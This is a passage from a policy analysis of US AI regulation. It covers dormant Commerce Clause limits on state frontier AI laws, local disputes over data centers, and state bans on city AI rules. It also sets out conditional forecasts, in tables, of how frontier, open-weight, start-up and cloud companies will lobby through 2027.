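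Courts have inferred from the Constitution's Commerce Clause that states may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it excessively, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. MultiState thinks New York's scope clause could help the state's law survive a challenge under this doctrine. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California forbid the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised nearly all of them in other states. That decision should help a state defend rules for models sold to its residents, but it offers less support for rules on what a Texas laboratory does with an unreleased model.

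### Data centers and local AI rules

AI companies need the cooperation of cities and counties to build data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run their models. Local governments usually control the zoning and often the water supply. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a proposed data center complex linked to Amazon. The developer continued the project outside the city limits, using a design that needed less water.

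The view that firms make concessions to get permission explains companies' behavior much better when they want to build data centers. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that would cover the cost of supplying its data centers, and not to ask local governments for property tax breaks. These concessions were financial and didn't give communities more legal power over its projects.

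OpenAI's Lehane wanted to leave electricity and environmental policy to the states. He did not mention zoning, so he was not asking for counties to keep a veto over data centers. Trump's December 2025 order told officials to draft a preemption law that would exclude data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Federal preemption of AI laws may therefore leave disputes over data centers to states and cities.

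State legislatures have started to take the power to regulate AI away from their cities. Route Fifty, a news site about state and local government, counted 12 bills barring local AI rules in nine states in May 2026. Two of the three frontier AI laws already bar such rules, and New York's doesn't address them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California's clause overrides only local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A California city could still decide how its own police department uses AI. Illinois went further by making the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State." Texas used nearly the same phrase when it took away Austin's power to regulate ride-hailing.

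OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, but neither necessarily asked for its ban on local rules. Lehane's list of what a state law needs does not include such a ban. The companies had little reason to fight for one, because no city had caused them the kind of trouble Austin caused Uber, and they had even less reason to object. The two companies best known for supporting state AI laws have thus sided with a state against Congress and, at least by implication, against its own cities.

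### Forecasts for 2027

The explanations predict different behavior from different kinds of company. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable models. Open-weight developers publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Start-ups mostly build products on other companies' models, and cloud owners rent out computers. Some companies fit more than one description, such as Google, which is both a frontier developer and a cloud owner. The forecasts run to the end of 2027 and assume that companies mostly act in their own interests.

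Suppose first that federal talks succeed, meaning that one chamber of Congress passes a bipartisan bill with mandatory duties for frontier developers. Those developers will probably accept the duties in return for an end to state rules, just as Uber and Lyft accepted higher pay standards in Washington State in return for an end to local rules. Open-weight developers will worry about duties they can't perform, such as recalling a model that thousands of people have already copied. Start-ups are mostly exempt from the frontier laws, so they would gain more from overriding state laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring.

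| Company | What it should seek if federal talks succeed | Sign that the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A federal law that replaces state frontier laws, even if it includes audits and testing | It endorses a new state bill stricter than the federal one |
| Open-weight developer | No liability for what others do with a downloaded model | It accepts a duty to monitor or withdraw models after release |
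| Start-up | An override of state laws on the uses of AI | Start-up groups support a bill that overrides only frontier laws |
| Cloud owner | Duties that fall on developers and not on those who rent them computers | It supports a duty to report customers' large training runs |

If the talks stall and neither chamber passes such a bill by the end of 2027, frontier developers have good reason to keep asking for matching state laws. Each matching law requires little extra from them and makes a very different one less likely. Cloud owners may behave more like Uber. If refusals like Tucson's spread, the theory of defensive preemption predicts that these companies will turn to state legislatures.

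| Company | What it should seek if federal talks stall | Sign that the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More state laws that closely follow Illinois's | It opposes a bill that copies Illinois's law |
| Open-weight developer | Narrower state bills, and court rulings against broad ones | It endorses a state bill that requires audits of open models |
| Start-up | Revenue thresholds that keep it exempt | Start-up groups ask a state to lower its threshold |
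| Cloud owner | State laws that limit local power to refuse data centers | Local refusals multiply, but it asks no legislature to step in |

Third, a large state could pass a much stricter law, such as one that lets California officials stop the release of a model. AI developers will probably then call for a national rule, as car makers and food companies did, and accept a tougher federal law than they would today. Few will stop serving California, because the market is too large to give up.

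| Company | What it should seek if a large state passes a much stricter law | Sign that the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A quick federal override, with stronger federal duties in return | It withdraws from the state, or complies without asking Congress for anything |
| Open-weight developer | A court ruling that the state can't control releases made elsewhere | It accepts state approval before publishing a model |
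| Start-up | A guarantee that it can keep using the models it builds on | Start-up groups support the law without asking for such a guarantee |
| Cloud owner | Freedom to train models in other states, if the law depends on where training happens | It expands training in the strict state despite such a law |

Anthropic is the company most likely to depart from the forecasts for frontier developers, and a much stricter state law would be the hardest test of its convictions. If Anthropic supported the law and asked Congress not to preempt it, even though officials could use it to stop the company's own releases, self-interest would explain very little of its position. If it asked Congress to replace the law with a weaker one, the sceptics would have the stronger case.
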